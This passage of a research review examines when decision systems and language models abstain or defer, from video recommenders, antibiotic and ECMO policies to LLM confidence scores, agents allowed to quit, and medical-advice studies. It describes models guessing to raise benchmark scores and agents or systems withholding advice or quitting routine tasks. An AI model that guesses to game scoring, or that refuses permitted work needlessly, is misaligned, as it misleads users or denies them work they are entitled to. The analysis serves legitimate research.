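The threshold passes if the share of poor items on past queries plus the margin is below α. With 1,000 past queries and a δ of 10%, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points, so if the lists had 15% poor items on past queries, the guaranteed limit is about 18.4%. With 10,000 queries, the margin falls to about 1.1 points.

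A query with many clearly good items gets a long list, and a difficult query gets a short list or an empty one. An empty list counts as having no poor items, so a system can satisfy the guarantee by withholding everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues define a good item by its rank among the candidates, for example the top 20%, so the best of a bad set still counts as good. They tested the method on search results from Yahoo! and MS MARCO, so their evidence is about relevance to a query rather than films people liked or products they bought.

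De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, use conformal risk control to limit recommendations of unwanted videos. Their data come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app where viewers can flag a video by pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report". The method keeps the share of flagged videos in a list, averaged over users, below a chosen level.

In their worked example, a system scores one unwanted video at 5 and three acceptable ones at 1. Any threshold high enough to remove the unwanted video also removes the other three, so the system can keep the unwanted share below 10% only by showing nothing.

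In the same example, a threshold between 1 and 5 removes the three acceptable videos and raises the unwanted share from 25% to 100%. De Toni and colleagues wrongly state that removing videos can't increase this share, which their guarantee requires. A footnote gives a standard repair, which is to judge each threshold by the worst result at any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can force the system to withhold more.

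To avoid short lists, the system replaces withheld videos with ones that the user has already watched and didn't flag. These replacements aren't completely safe, since viewers sometimes flag a video only on the second viewing. The system exceeded the limit when it could reuse any unflagged video, but stayed within it when it reused only videos that the user had watched for at least a moment the first time. Requiring a longer viewing time left fewer replacements and therefore shorter lists.

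The test compared removing videos with replacing them, using lists of up to 20 videos and data from 5,657 users. Removing videos usually cut unwanted content by more than the target but sharply reduced the quality of the ranking. Replacing them preserved more of that quality. Both approaches removed some new videos that users would have watched, and the test can't show how people would react to seeing more repeats.

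The number of videos withheld depends on the limit and on how well the score separates wanted from unwanted videos. At a limit of zero, the system has to remove or replace every video, because the formula adds 1/(n + 1) to the observed risk, so no threshold that leaves videos in the list can meet the limit. Models that learned from the flags had to replace more videos than models that ignored them, probably because flags are rare. The analysis excluded the 71% of users who never flagged anything, and about 96% of those it included flagged fewer than one video in a hundred.

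A single threshold for everyone also affects users unevenly. People who flag often strongly influence the threshold, so people who rarely flag lose more videos than their own limit would require. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user, but only users with enough recorded activity could have one.

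## Tests on recorded medical and hiring decisions

Researchers can check a film recommender's predictions against ratings hidden from it, but records of treatment or hiring rarely show how a different decision would have turned out. Tests of abstention are most trustworthy on the few records that show this.

### Antibiotics

A doctor who suspects a urinary tract infection usually prescribes an antibiotic at once. A laboratory can grow the bacteria and test several drugs on them, but this takes days. Researchers can later use the recorded results to see which drugs would have worked on the bacteria, including drugs the patient never took.

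Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used such records from two Boston hospitals. They trained a system on 11,865 samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016. The system chose among four antibiotics, two first-line and two second-line. The second-line drugs work more often, but heavy use makes bacteria in the wider population resistant.

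The score for each prescription combines the two aims. An effective first-line drug scores 1, an effective second-line drug 0.92, an ineffective first-line drug 0.08 and an ineffective second-line drug 0, so one ineffective prescription is as bad as 11.5 needless second-line ones.

Deferring to the doctor is a fifth option. It scores whatever the doctor's own prescription scored, plus a bonus of up to 0.10. With a bonus of 0.05, the system should override the doctor only when it expects to score more than 0.05 higher. Sawarni and colleagues add a similar bonus to the value of a coin toss, whereas this test adds it to the score of the doctor's actual prescription.

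As the bonus rose, the system went from deferring on 45% of patients to deferring on 85%. Among the patients it kept, its advantage over doctors grew from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points for ineffective prescriptions, and from 20 to 29 points for second-line use. These gains look different when spread over all patients:

| | Ineffective prescriptions | Second-line drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
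| System that defers on 85% | about 11.4% | about 29% |
| System that defers on 45% | about 10.8% | about 23% |
| System that never defers | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |

Each figure in the deferral rows is the gain among patients who received a recommendation, multiplied by their share of all patients. At the higher deferral rate, the system prevents one ineffective prescription for every 32 recommendations instead of one for every 50, but it makes so few recommendations that the total benefit falls by more than half.

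On these records, the system that never defers does better on both outcomes than either version that defers. Boominathan and colleagues' reason for deferring is that doctors who see too many computer alerts start to ignore them. On the study's scale, the system without deferral gains about 3.7 points per 100 patients over the doctors, and the one that defers on 45% of patients gains about 1.9. If doctors followed all the advice from the system that defers, they would have to ignore about half the advice from the other for the two gains to be equal. The records can't show how much advice doctors would ignore.

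The last row of the table shows a simple rule that needs no model, which is to prescribe nitrofurantoin, a first-line drug, to everyone. Only 11.0% of the infections in the test period were resistant to it, so this rule would have done better than the doctors on both measures. The system that never defers barely improves on the rule. With a different weighting, though, the system cut ineffective prescriptions to 8.9% while using second-line drugs for 30.4% of patients, which the simple rule can't do. Neither calculation accounts for side effects or patients who can't take a particular drug.

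The fallback also changed during the study. Doctors chose nitrofurantoin for 16% of patients in the training years and 34.5% in the test years, so the system was trained to defer based on prescribing habits that doctors had partly given up by the time it was tested. Antibiotic resistance also changes over time, and these records end in 2016.

### Hospital care pathways

Sorting patients into categories is easier to test than treating them, because the right category doesn't depend on which treatment they received. Doku tested a system that assigns each hospital stay to one of 12 care pathways. It is meant for prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves care in advance. The system would route the clear cases and leave the rest to manual review.

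The test used 10,000 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The confidence score combined the gap between the two most likely pathways with the share of relevant information present in the record. The last two columns below show approximate counts calculated from the coverage and accuracy.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% | 3,480 | 6,520 |
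| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | 1,480 | 820 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | 690 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | 280 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | 89 | 1 |

Accuracy rises at every step, as Doku's theorem requires of a usable confidence score. But the model is weak, so it reaches high accuracy on only a small minority of stays. At a threshold of 0.95, reviewers still handle more than 99% of the work. The 98.6% accuracy is also based on only about 90 stays. With one error in 90, the lower end of the Wilson interval is about 94%.

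Doku suggests that 86% accuracy might be enough for low-risk uses, such as confirming a standard follow-up after surgery. At that rate, about 110 of 800 assignments would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily someone would notice and correct the errors.

The scores were too low in part of the range. The system was right in 86% of the 424 stays with scores between 0.65 and 0.82. Under the cost rule, a designer who needed a probability of 0.84 would withhold all 424 recommendations, although on average they were accurate enough. Recalibrating the scores would let the system answer more cases at the same stated cost.

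An algorithm derived the 12 pathways from patterns in the records, so a "correct" assignment may not be the one a clinician would choose. The thresholds also may not work on other data. Doku compared the mix of pathways in MIMIC-IV with the mix in a synthetic set of Medicare claims and found a correlation of only 0.16.

### Children on ECMO

The records for ECMO, the life-support treatment described in the first section, show only what followed the clinicians' own choices. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues tested their count rule on the records of 78 children, which averaged 80 hours. Every hour, the system decides whether to raise, lower or leave alone each of four controls, such as the flow of blood through the machine. It gains points when vital signs and blood tests move towards their target ranges. It loses 5 points for a first abnormal neurological assessment and gains 5 for a recovery.

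The study compared three versions of the rule with an unconstrained policy and with a model trained to imitate the clinicians:

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% |
| At least 5 similar records | −3.04 | 20% |
| At least 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| At least 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

With the threshold at 5, the estimated gain over imitation is 1.28 points, about a quarter of the penalty for a first abnormal assessment. The unconstrained policy appears to gain more than three times as much.

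#### Why the highest estimate may be the least reliable

No child received the treatment that these policies recommend, so the values are predictions from off-policy evaluation. The study uses *fitted Q-evaluation*, which works backwards from the records:

1. Train a model to predict the points that follow each action in the next hour.
2. Use the model to predict how the child would do in the hour after that if the new policy chose the action.
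3. Add the two, retrain the model on the total, and repeat.

The model learns from recorded outcomes for actions that clinicians often took, but extrapolates for actions with few records. The unconstrained policy differs from the clinicians' choices in 68% of hours, so much of its estimate probably depends on extrapolation.

An unconstrained policy also tends to pick actions that look good by chance, as ordinary learning did in Laroche and colleagues' tests. These errors add up over many decisions, so the policy can look much better than it is.

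Testing a policy on separate patients would normally expose this problem, but here it does so only in part. The study trained each policy and the evaluation model on the same two thirds of the children. For the other children, the model predicted a value from their starting conditions, without using their later outcomes. A lucky recovery in the training data could therefore lead the policy to favour an action and also raise the estimated value of that action.

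The estimates also cover only roughly the first ten hours, because each repetition extends the prediction by about an hour and the study used ten. They wouldn't include a brain injury on the third day, although preventing such injuries is one of the system's main goals. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues also evaluated the four controls separately, so the results don't show what would happen if the system changed several at once.

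The unconstrained policy may include real improvements, but the records aren't enough to distinguish them from errors in the model.

#### What disagreement measures

Disagreement is the share of hours in which the policy's preferred action differs from what the clinician did. It doesn't measure the rate of harm, because the clinician may have been wrong or both choices may have been fine. It also counts every difference equally, so failing to raise the oxygen in an emergency adds as much as a trivial adjustment.

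Clinicians didn't change each control in most hours, so a system that never changed anything would also have low disagreement with them. The count rule has low disagreement almost by design, because it copies the clinicians' habits wherever records are scarce.

The study combines value and agreement in one score, which is highest (0.65) for the threshold of 5. The other two thresholds each score 0.63, imitation scores 0.50 and the unconstrained policy scores 0.47. But the study rescales each measure between the best and worst results in the comparison, so adding or removing a policy could change every other policy's score. If the unconstrained policy's value is inflated, the top of the value scale is inflated too.

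#### How much the system left to clinicians' habits

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues don't appear to report how often the system fell back on clinicians' habits. The disagreement rate doesn't measure this, because the system's recommendation can match a clinician's choice after a comparison of well-supported alternatives, or only because the rule allowed no other option. Like SPIBB, the rule also applies to single actions, so in a given hour the system can follow clinicians' habits for some of the possible actions and not for others.

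The method sorts the training hours into 100 groups of similar states, averaging about 42 hours per group. With a threshold of 15, an action must account for more than a third of the hours in an average group before the system can choose it freely. If "leave alone" is the only action that qualifies, the system has nothing to choose between and copies the clinicians. This may be why raising the threshold from 10 to 15 made so little difference.

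A threshold of 5 has the opposite problem. Because the rule counts hours, all five could come from one child during one night, which is much weaker evidence than one hour from each of five children. Counting different patients would measure support better, though with 78 children few actions would pass.

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that neither the estimated value nor agreement with clinicians establishes that the system is safe or helps patients, and that the system needs testing at other hospitals before any clinical use.

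### Sepsis treatment without abstention

Other researchers discourage unsupported actions without handing a case back to a clinician. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used records of 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, their system sets doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

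A component called the guardian classifies each combination of patient state and dose as inside or outside the range of the records. Training limits how often the policy may go outside that range and sets further limits on low blood oxygen and low urine output. The guardian checks the patient's state as well as the dose because a series of ordinary doses can still lead to a condition the records don't cover.

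The limit on unsupported decisions is an average over patients. A patient unlike anyone in the records still gets a recommended dose. A system that could abstain would pass that case to a doctor. The ECMO rule falls between these two approaches because it always produces an action but follows clinicians' usual practice when support is low.

Yan and colleagues estimate mortality at 1.4% under their policy and 6.3% under standard care, a reduction of 78%, or about 49 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. No patient was actually treated under the policy, and such a large effect from adjusting two familiar treatments would be extraordinary. The reported margin of error reflects variation across five training runs and doesn't account for bias in the records.

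Confounding is a particular concern with vasopressors. Doctors give the highest doses to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, and many of those patients die. High doses can therefore look harmful in the records even if they help. The system accounts for recorded differences between patients, but unrecorded differences in severity will distort the estimate. The guardian doesn't solve this, because it checks only support.

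Adding the guardian to existing methods made them agree with the clinicians more often. One version of the system almost never agreed with them without the guardian, and the study gives no mortality estimate for that version. Adding the guardian raised agreement to 55%. It also raised agreement from 79% to 91% for *conservative Q-learning*, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, but that method's estimated mortality rose from 4.9% to 5.5%.

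The ECMO study also found that policies closer to recorded practice had worse estimated results. Keeping policies close to recorded practice may block real improvements, or it may remove gains that existed only in the model. These records can't show which, so neither study can measure how much real improvement, if any, the constraint prevented.

One response is to build simulated patients, on whom researchers can try any treatment. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built them from sepsis records by combining simple equations for the body's responses with a neural network that learns how each patient departs from those equations. Researchers can use the simulator to compare methods that penalise unsupported actions, such as conservative Q-learning. But when a policy chooses a treatment that doctors never gave, the simulated result depends on the equations and the network's extrapolation,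 so a policy can do well in the simulator by exploiting the same gaps in the data.

### Job interviews

Hiring records have a similar gap, because an employer never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested language models on interview answers written by another language model instead of by real applicants. The main test used 216 answers to questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations.

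For each answer, the system could recommend advancing the candidate, recommend against it, or defer. A recommendation against advancing counts as a decision, not an abstention. Alsayed compared the system's decisions with reference judgements prepared largely by AI, so a decision that differs from the reference is not necessarily a mistake.

| Method | Coverage | Disagreement among decisions | Disagreements per 100 answers received | Answers deferred |
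|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 1.4 | 62 |
| Evidence, quotation and consistency checks | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) | 3.2 | 32 |
| Evidence check only | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) | 4.2 | 16 |

The scores-only method had the fewest disagreements on both measures, but it also deferred the most. Under the reference judgements, only 22 of the 216 answers warranted deferral, so at least 40 of this method's 62 deferrals were on answers judged clear enough to decide. For the method with all three checks, the same calculation gives at least 10 such deferrals. An employer would have to weigh the scores-only method's extra deferrals against its four fewer disagreements.

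#### Why the methods kept different answers

These three methods use different criteria for when an answer is too uncertain, not different thresholds on one confidence score, so the 154 answers that the first method decided may not all be among the 200 that the last one decided.

The scores-only method rates an answer from 1 to 4 on each of three criteria. It advances a candidate whose average is at least 3, rejects one whose average is 1.5 or lower, and defers in between. The method with all three checks looks for evidence of good or bad practice on each criterion. It advances a candidate only if it finds evidence of good practice on every criterion, rejects one if it finds clear evidence of bad practice on any criterion, and otherwise defers.

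If a candidate scores 4, 4 and 1, and the 1 reflects a plainly bad practice, the first method advances her because the average is 3, but the second rejects her. If all three scores are 2 because the answer is vague, both methods defer. A method may have a lower disagreement rate because it judges answers better or because it decided easier ones. To tell which, Alsayed would have to compare the methods on the answers they all decided, or adjust them to decide the same share of answers.

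#### The consistency check

The quotation check confirms that the words a model cites as evidence appear in the answer, but not that they support the conclusion. It had little effect, reducing the number of decisions from 200 to 195 and disagreements from nine to eight.

The consistency check then compared three differently worded versions of each answer. If the versions meant the same thing but the system had not reached the same decision on all three, it deferred on all of them. This check withheld 11 more decisions, of which 10 had agreed with the reference. Those 10 came from five sets in which the system had advanced two versions and deferred on the third, so the check withheld the two decisions to advance.

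An earlier round of testing, on another 216 answers, looked more promising. The check withheld 26 decisions, 11 of which disagreed with the reference. Withholding 26 at random would have caught three or four disagreements. In the main test, the check withheld 11 decisions and caught one disagreement, compared with about 0.4 expected from withholding 11 at random. The check may work better on some questions than on others, but each round had only 24 underlying interview scenarios, too few to tell.

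The other results also shifted between rounds. Disagreement for the evidence check alone fell from 13.1% in the earlier round to 4.5% in the main test, where no two methods differed by that much. The three methods ranked in the same order both times, and that ranking is better evidence than the exact rates.

The same family of language models wrote the answers and prepared most of the reference judgements, so the two could share blind spots. Also, nobody in the study asked a follow-up question or reviewed a deferred answer, and deferral helps a candidate with an incomplete answer only if someone does one of these.

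## Tests of language models that can decline to answer or act

The hiring system in the last section used rules outside the language model to decide when to defer. A language model can also abstain in its reply, by writing "I don't know" or pointing out that a question has no answer, or separate software can score each answer and withhold those below a threshold. An *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as email or a bank account, can also stop before a risky step.

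Scoring free text is harder than scoring a class label, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare four scores in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. The simplest is the average log-probability that the model gave to each piece of text in its answer. Another is the probability that the model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true.

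To calculate *semantic entropy*, software groups several answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. If nine out of ten answers are Canberra and one is Sydney, the entropy is about 0.33. If the ten answers are split four, three and three among three cities, it is about 1.09, which is a stronger reason to abstain. The score does not detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

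The fourth score comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Running it adds little computation, but training it requires answers already marked right or wrong.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues test three such methods. TruthRL gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. R-Tuning finds training questions beyond the model's knowledge and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". UCPO uses rewards like TruthRL's but adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

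Each trained model abstains at its own rate, so a fair comparison needs equal coverage, as it did for the shop sessions. Zhang and colleagues adjust the threshold until both systems have the same coverage, c, and compare their selective risk:

selective risk = r₀/c − A − W(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. W is the share of abstentions on which the original model's answer was wrong.

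In the thousand-case example, r₀ is 20%, c is 70%, A is zero and W is 165/300, or 55%, which gives the same 5% risk as before. If training had also corrected 14 more answers than it made wrong, A would be 14/700 and the risk would fall to 3%. The system would then seem better at abstaining, even though its choice of when to abstain had not improved.

On average, the original answer was wrong in 84.3% of the cases where TruthRL abstained. The figure was only 59.5% for a threshold on log-probability, but 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk because it also answered better, with a net gain of about 5 points.

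Zhang and colleagues then tried training a model only to answer correctly and applying a confidence threshold afterwards. They tested three models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), without letting the models look anything up. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine combinations, using confidence scores from a probe. Coverage is the same within each row but differs between rows.

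| Method that learns to abstain | Its selective risk | Threshold on the original model | Accuracy training, then a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, standard rewards | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a threshold to the original model without further training. Only TruthRL was competitive with accuracy training plus a threshold. Across three versions of TruthRL's rewards, accuracy training with a threshold had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. This average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower.

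The threshold is preferable mainly because a designer can adjust it later without retraining the model. But even in the best results in the table, more than a fifth of the released answers are wrong, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested larger models or agents.

As a side effect, accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less useful, especially for Llama. A new probe trained on the updated model stayed more useful, so a team that updates its model should also refit the confidence score.

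#### Deciding before answering

A model can save computation by abstaining before it attempts an answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. To label the training problems, they had the original model try each one five times. A maths problem counts as solvable if at least one attempt is correct. This test is generous, because a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass it 67% of the time, even though any single answer would probably be wrong.

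Fine-tuning models to reproduce these labels cut their performance to an average of 34% of its original level in maths and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for choosing the right label, left performance roughly unchanged.

A model can also abstain at about the right rate but on the wrong problems. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But its decision to attempt or abstain was right only 79.0% of the time, and attempting every problem would have been right 81.8% of the time. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

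That version scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both kinds of decision equal weight. Checking whether five full answers agreed scored only slightly lower, at 0.78, but the trained model needed only about 151 tokens (pieces of text) per problem to decide. In science, however, Qwen3-14B scored 0.57 with reinforcement learning and about 0.60 with two kinds of fine-tuning.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

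Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 questions on a test of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. Under the usual scoring, which gives a point for each correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 70. A developer who selects models by this score will tend to select ones that guess.

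The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the target, t. This is the cost rule with a benefit of 1, a harm of t/(1 − t) and a fallback value of 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

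With a target of 0.75, the model that abstained on 40 questions still scores 60 points, while the model that guessed scores 70 − 90 = −20.

Kalai and colleagues want this scoring used in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which checks whether models can repair software. Earlier work mostly put penalties in special tests for false answers, where they do little to offset the incentive to guess in other tests. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the threshold, since developers are unlikely to agree on an unstated one.

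Changing the scoring rule may not change what a model does. TruthRL's standard rewards are the same rule with a target of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which correspond to targets of 0.25 and 0.75. With Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, coverage was 73.9% at the first setting and 72.7% at the second. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. They also cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, which found it hard to change a trained model's answer rate through instructions. Penalties would still make the scores fairer, but models may need other changes before they follow a stated target.

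Tests that score abstentions separately from wrong answers still seem uncommon. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (November 2025) states that the vast majority of current evaluations mark responses as simply right or wrong, though it cites a 2024 source for this. It adds that the human ratings used in training often favour confident answers over hedged ones, which also discourages models from abstaining.

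One exception is *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test of medical advice from the company Cortico, where a model can score worse than a rule that escalates every patient. Among 20 models tested on 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 73.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 68.5 and 71.1, too close to the top score to be distinguished from it. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, so on this scale a clinic would do better to escalate every patient than to use it.

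These scores depend on Cortico's rules for judging the answers. In a blind check on 250 new cases, the rules failed three of the criteria set in advance. Cortico then set aside the group of cases that caused most of the problems and repeated the check on another 250 cases. This time the rules passed five of six criteria.

### Questions that have no answer

Even the most capable model should abstain on some questions. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, and "How long should I take it for?" doesn't name the drug. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with unknown answers, outdated information or no objective answer. It counts a response as an abstention if the response declines to give a definitive answer.

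AbstentionBench tested 20 models that were current in mid-2025 and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in maths and science, the subjects this training focuses on. One plausible reason is that reasoning training usually rewards reaching a final answer, as do tests that mark answers only right or wrong. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show whether either model still has the problem.

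*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that models often contain the information they need to decide when to abstain. It found internal signs of whether a problem was solvable, yet the models often failed to abstain on unsolvable ones. This fits with the success of probes in Zhang and colleagues' tests, since a probe can use internal information that the answer doesn't reflect. The paper also proposes a way to improve abstention in reasoning models.

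A model could get a perfect score on unanswerable questions by abstaining on everything, so a useful test also needs questions that should get a definite answer. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared models' advice on preventive care with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades screening tests and similar services. The models departed from the panel mainly because they avoided definitive statements. Newer models agreed with the panel much more often, and certain prompt wordings increased agreement further.

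#### Scientific claims

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, base abstention on the evidence for a claim instead of the language model's own confidence. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions and marks the critical ones.
2. A separate model compares each condition with each sentence of evidence, and estimates the probability that the sentence supports or contradicts it.
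3. Fixed rules combine the results. The system refutes a claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and supports it only if the evidence supports all of them. Every other claim gets the label "not enough information".
4. The system abstains if its confidence is below a threshold.

"Not enough information" is one of the possible answers here, not an abstention, and it can be wrong if the evidence settles the claim.

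The confidence score can be too high when a claim has more than one critical condition. For each condition, the system takes the gap between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction, and it uses the largest gap as its confidence in the whole claim. Suppose a claim says that a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 70. If the gap is 0.95 for lowering blood pressure and 0.40 for age, which only just counts as support, the system's confidence is 0.95, even though the claim fails if either condition does. Using the smallest gap would be more cautious.

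Tests with six language models used SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy differed little among the language models, while withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error rate when the system was still answering a moderate share of cases. The differences may be small partly because the language model only splits the claim, and the same separate model and rules do the rest.

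The study sets no penalty for abstaining. Under Chow's rule, a system that can abstain without penalty should do so whenever it might be wrong, so the system in this study answers only because it has to meet a coverage requirement.

### Agents that can quit

A wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it, but an agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file or sending a payment. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents are safer when their instructions allow them to quit. The agents were tested in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, so mistakes damage nothing real. In its tasks, a careless step could do harm, for instance because the user left out an important detail.

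Across 12 models from 2025, explicit instructions to quit raised safety by an average of 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Proprietary models gained 0.64, so the others must have gained less than 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A developer can add the instructions to an existing agent in a few sentences, without any training.

The small loss of helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work. ToolEmu concentrates on hazardous tasks, where an agent that continues may not help the user anyway. In an office where 99 tasks out of 100 are routine, most of the lost helpfulness would come from quitting routine tasks. To measure it, researchers would have to count how often the agent quit and how many of those tasks it would have completed safely. They would also need to repeat the test with 2026 models and real tools, since the simulated tools and automated grading can make mistakes.

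Timing also matters, because an agent that quits halfway through a task, unlike one that quits before starting, can leave a mess. Suppose an agent has to move a customer's records to a new system, and it deletes each old record after copying it. If it stops after half the records, neither system is complete. It would be safer for the agent to copy every record, then decide whether to continue, and only then start deleting.

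### Advice to do nothing

Medical tests of language models often measure whether a model advises against unnecessary care. Such advice is a recommendation rather than an abstention, but these tests show how often advice to do nothing is wrong.

A 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, by researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the Israeli health organisation Clalit, tested six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Press reports don't name the models, so the results can't be matched to particular versions. According to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*, the researchers took 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against wasteful medical care, and for each one wrote ten scenarios in which a test or treatment was unnecessary and five in which it was needed. For example, a young man whose back hurts after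 moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may.

According to *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), a Russian press report, each model responded to all 225 scenarios three times, which gave 4,050 responses. The models recommended an intervention in 5.4% of the responses where none was needed (about 146 of 2,700) and advised against a necessary one in 0.6% of the others (about 8 of 1,350). The counts in parentheses are inferred from the study design.

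Nearly nine tenths of the unnecessary recommendations came from two topics. The models recommended an ultrasound for small thyroid nodules in 42.8% of responses (77 of 180) and an electrocardiogram for low-risk patients in 28.3% (51 of 180). In the other 13 topics, the rate was about 0.8%.

The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology disagree about scanning these nodules, so some of the responses counted as errors may have followed one group's guideline rather than the other's. A system that abstained on both topics would have avoided most of the unnecessary recommendations. But it would have withheld advice in the 180 responses on those topics where the patient did need the test, and its designers would have had to identify the two topics in advance.

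A score based on one model's consistency across repeated runs would probably not have identified the disputed cases. Dean Ariel, one of the study's leaders, told ynet (*שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק*) that a model only rarely changed its recommendation between the three runs. Different models disagreed far more, with rates of unnecessary testing on identical cases ranging from below 10% to 80%, according to the JC. Comparing models from different companies might therefore reveal such cases.

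The low rate of missed care was also measured under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote the scenarios to make the right decision clear, and each was a single request in English with no patient pressing for a test. An AI system graded the answers, and doctors then reviewed its grades.

A study by Stanford and Harvard researchers found the opposite pattern in messier cases. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that the study tested 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Failing to recommend something necessary, such as a blood test or a follow-up visit, accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. Each case had about 42 possible actions, so a model can easily leave one out, whereas each scenario in the Israeli study centred on a single intervention.

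For comparison, the researchers included a rule that always recommended doing nothing. It caused severe harm in one in 3.5 cases, compared with one in 4.5 for the worst model and one in 11.5 for the best. If a system does nothing when it abstains, its abstentions in cases like these would be more dangerous than the worst model's advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash became less safe when the researchers told it to recommend only what it was sure of, and GPT-5 became safer when they told it to recommend more.

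## Experiments with people who receive or lose advice

In most tests so far, nobody read the advice, so researchers had to assume how people would respond. They usually assume that a person follows every recommendation and decides the remaining cases as well as she would have without the system. If that is wrong, the system's accuracy on the cases where it gives advice doesn't determine how accurate the final decisions are.

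In the thousand-case example, the system makes 700 recommendations, of which 665 are good, and hands back 300 cases. A physician who follows all the advice and is right on 80% of the 300 handed back gets 665 + 240 = 905 cases right. If she turns down enough good advice to be right on only 90% of the 700, and her accuracy on the 300 slips to 75%, she gets 630 + 225 = 855 right, although the system's selective risk is still 5%.

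An experiment needs to measure accuracy where the system shows advice, accuracy where it withholds advice, and the time or effort people spend. Few experiments measure all three. Researchers disagree about the effects of withholding advice. It may protect people from wrong advice, but people may also take the silence as reassurance or trust the remaining advice too much.

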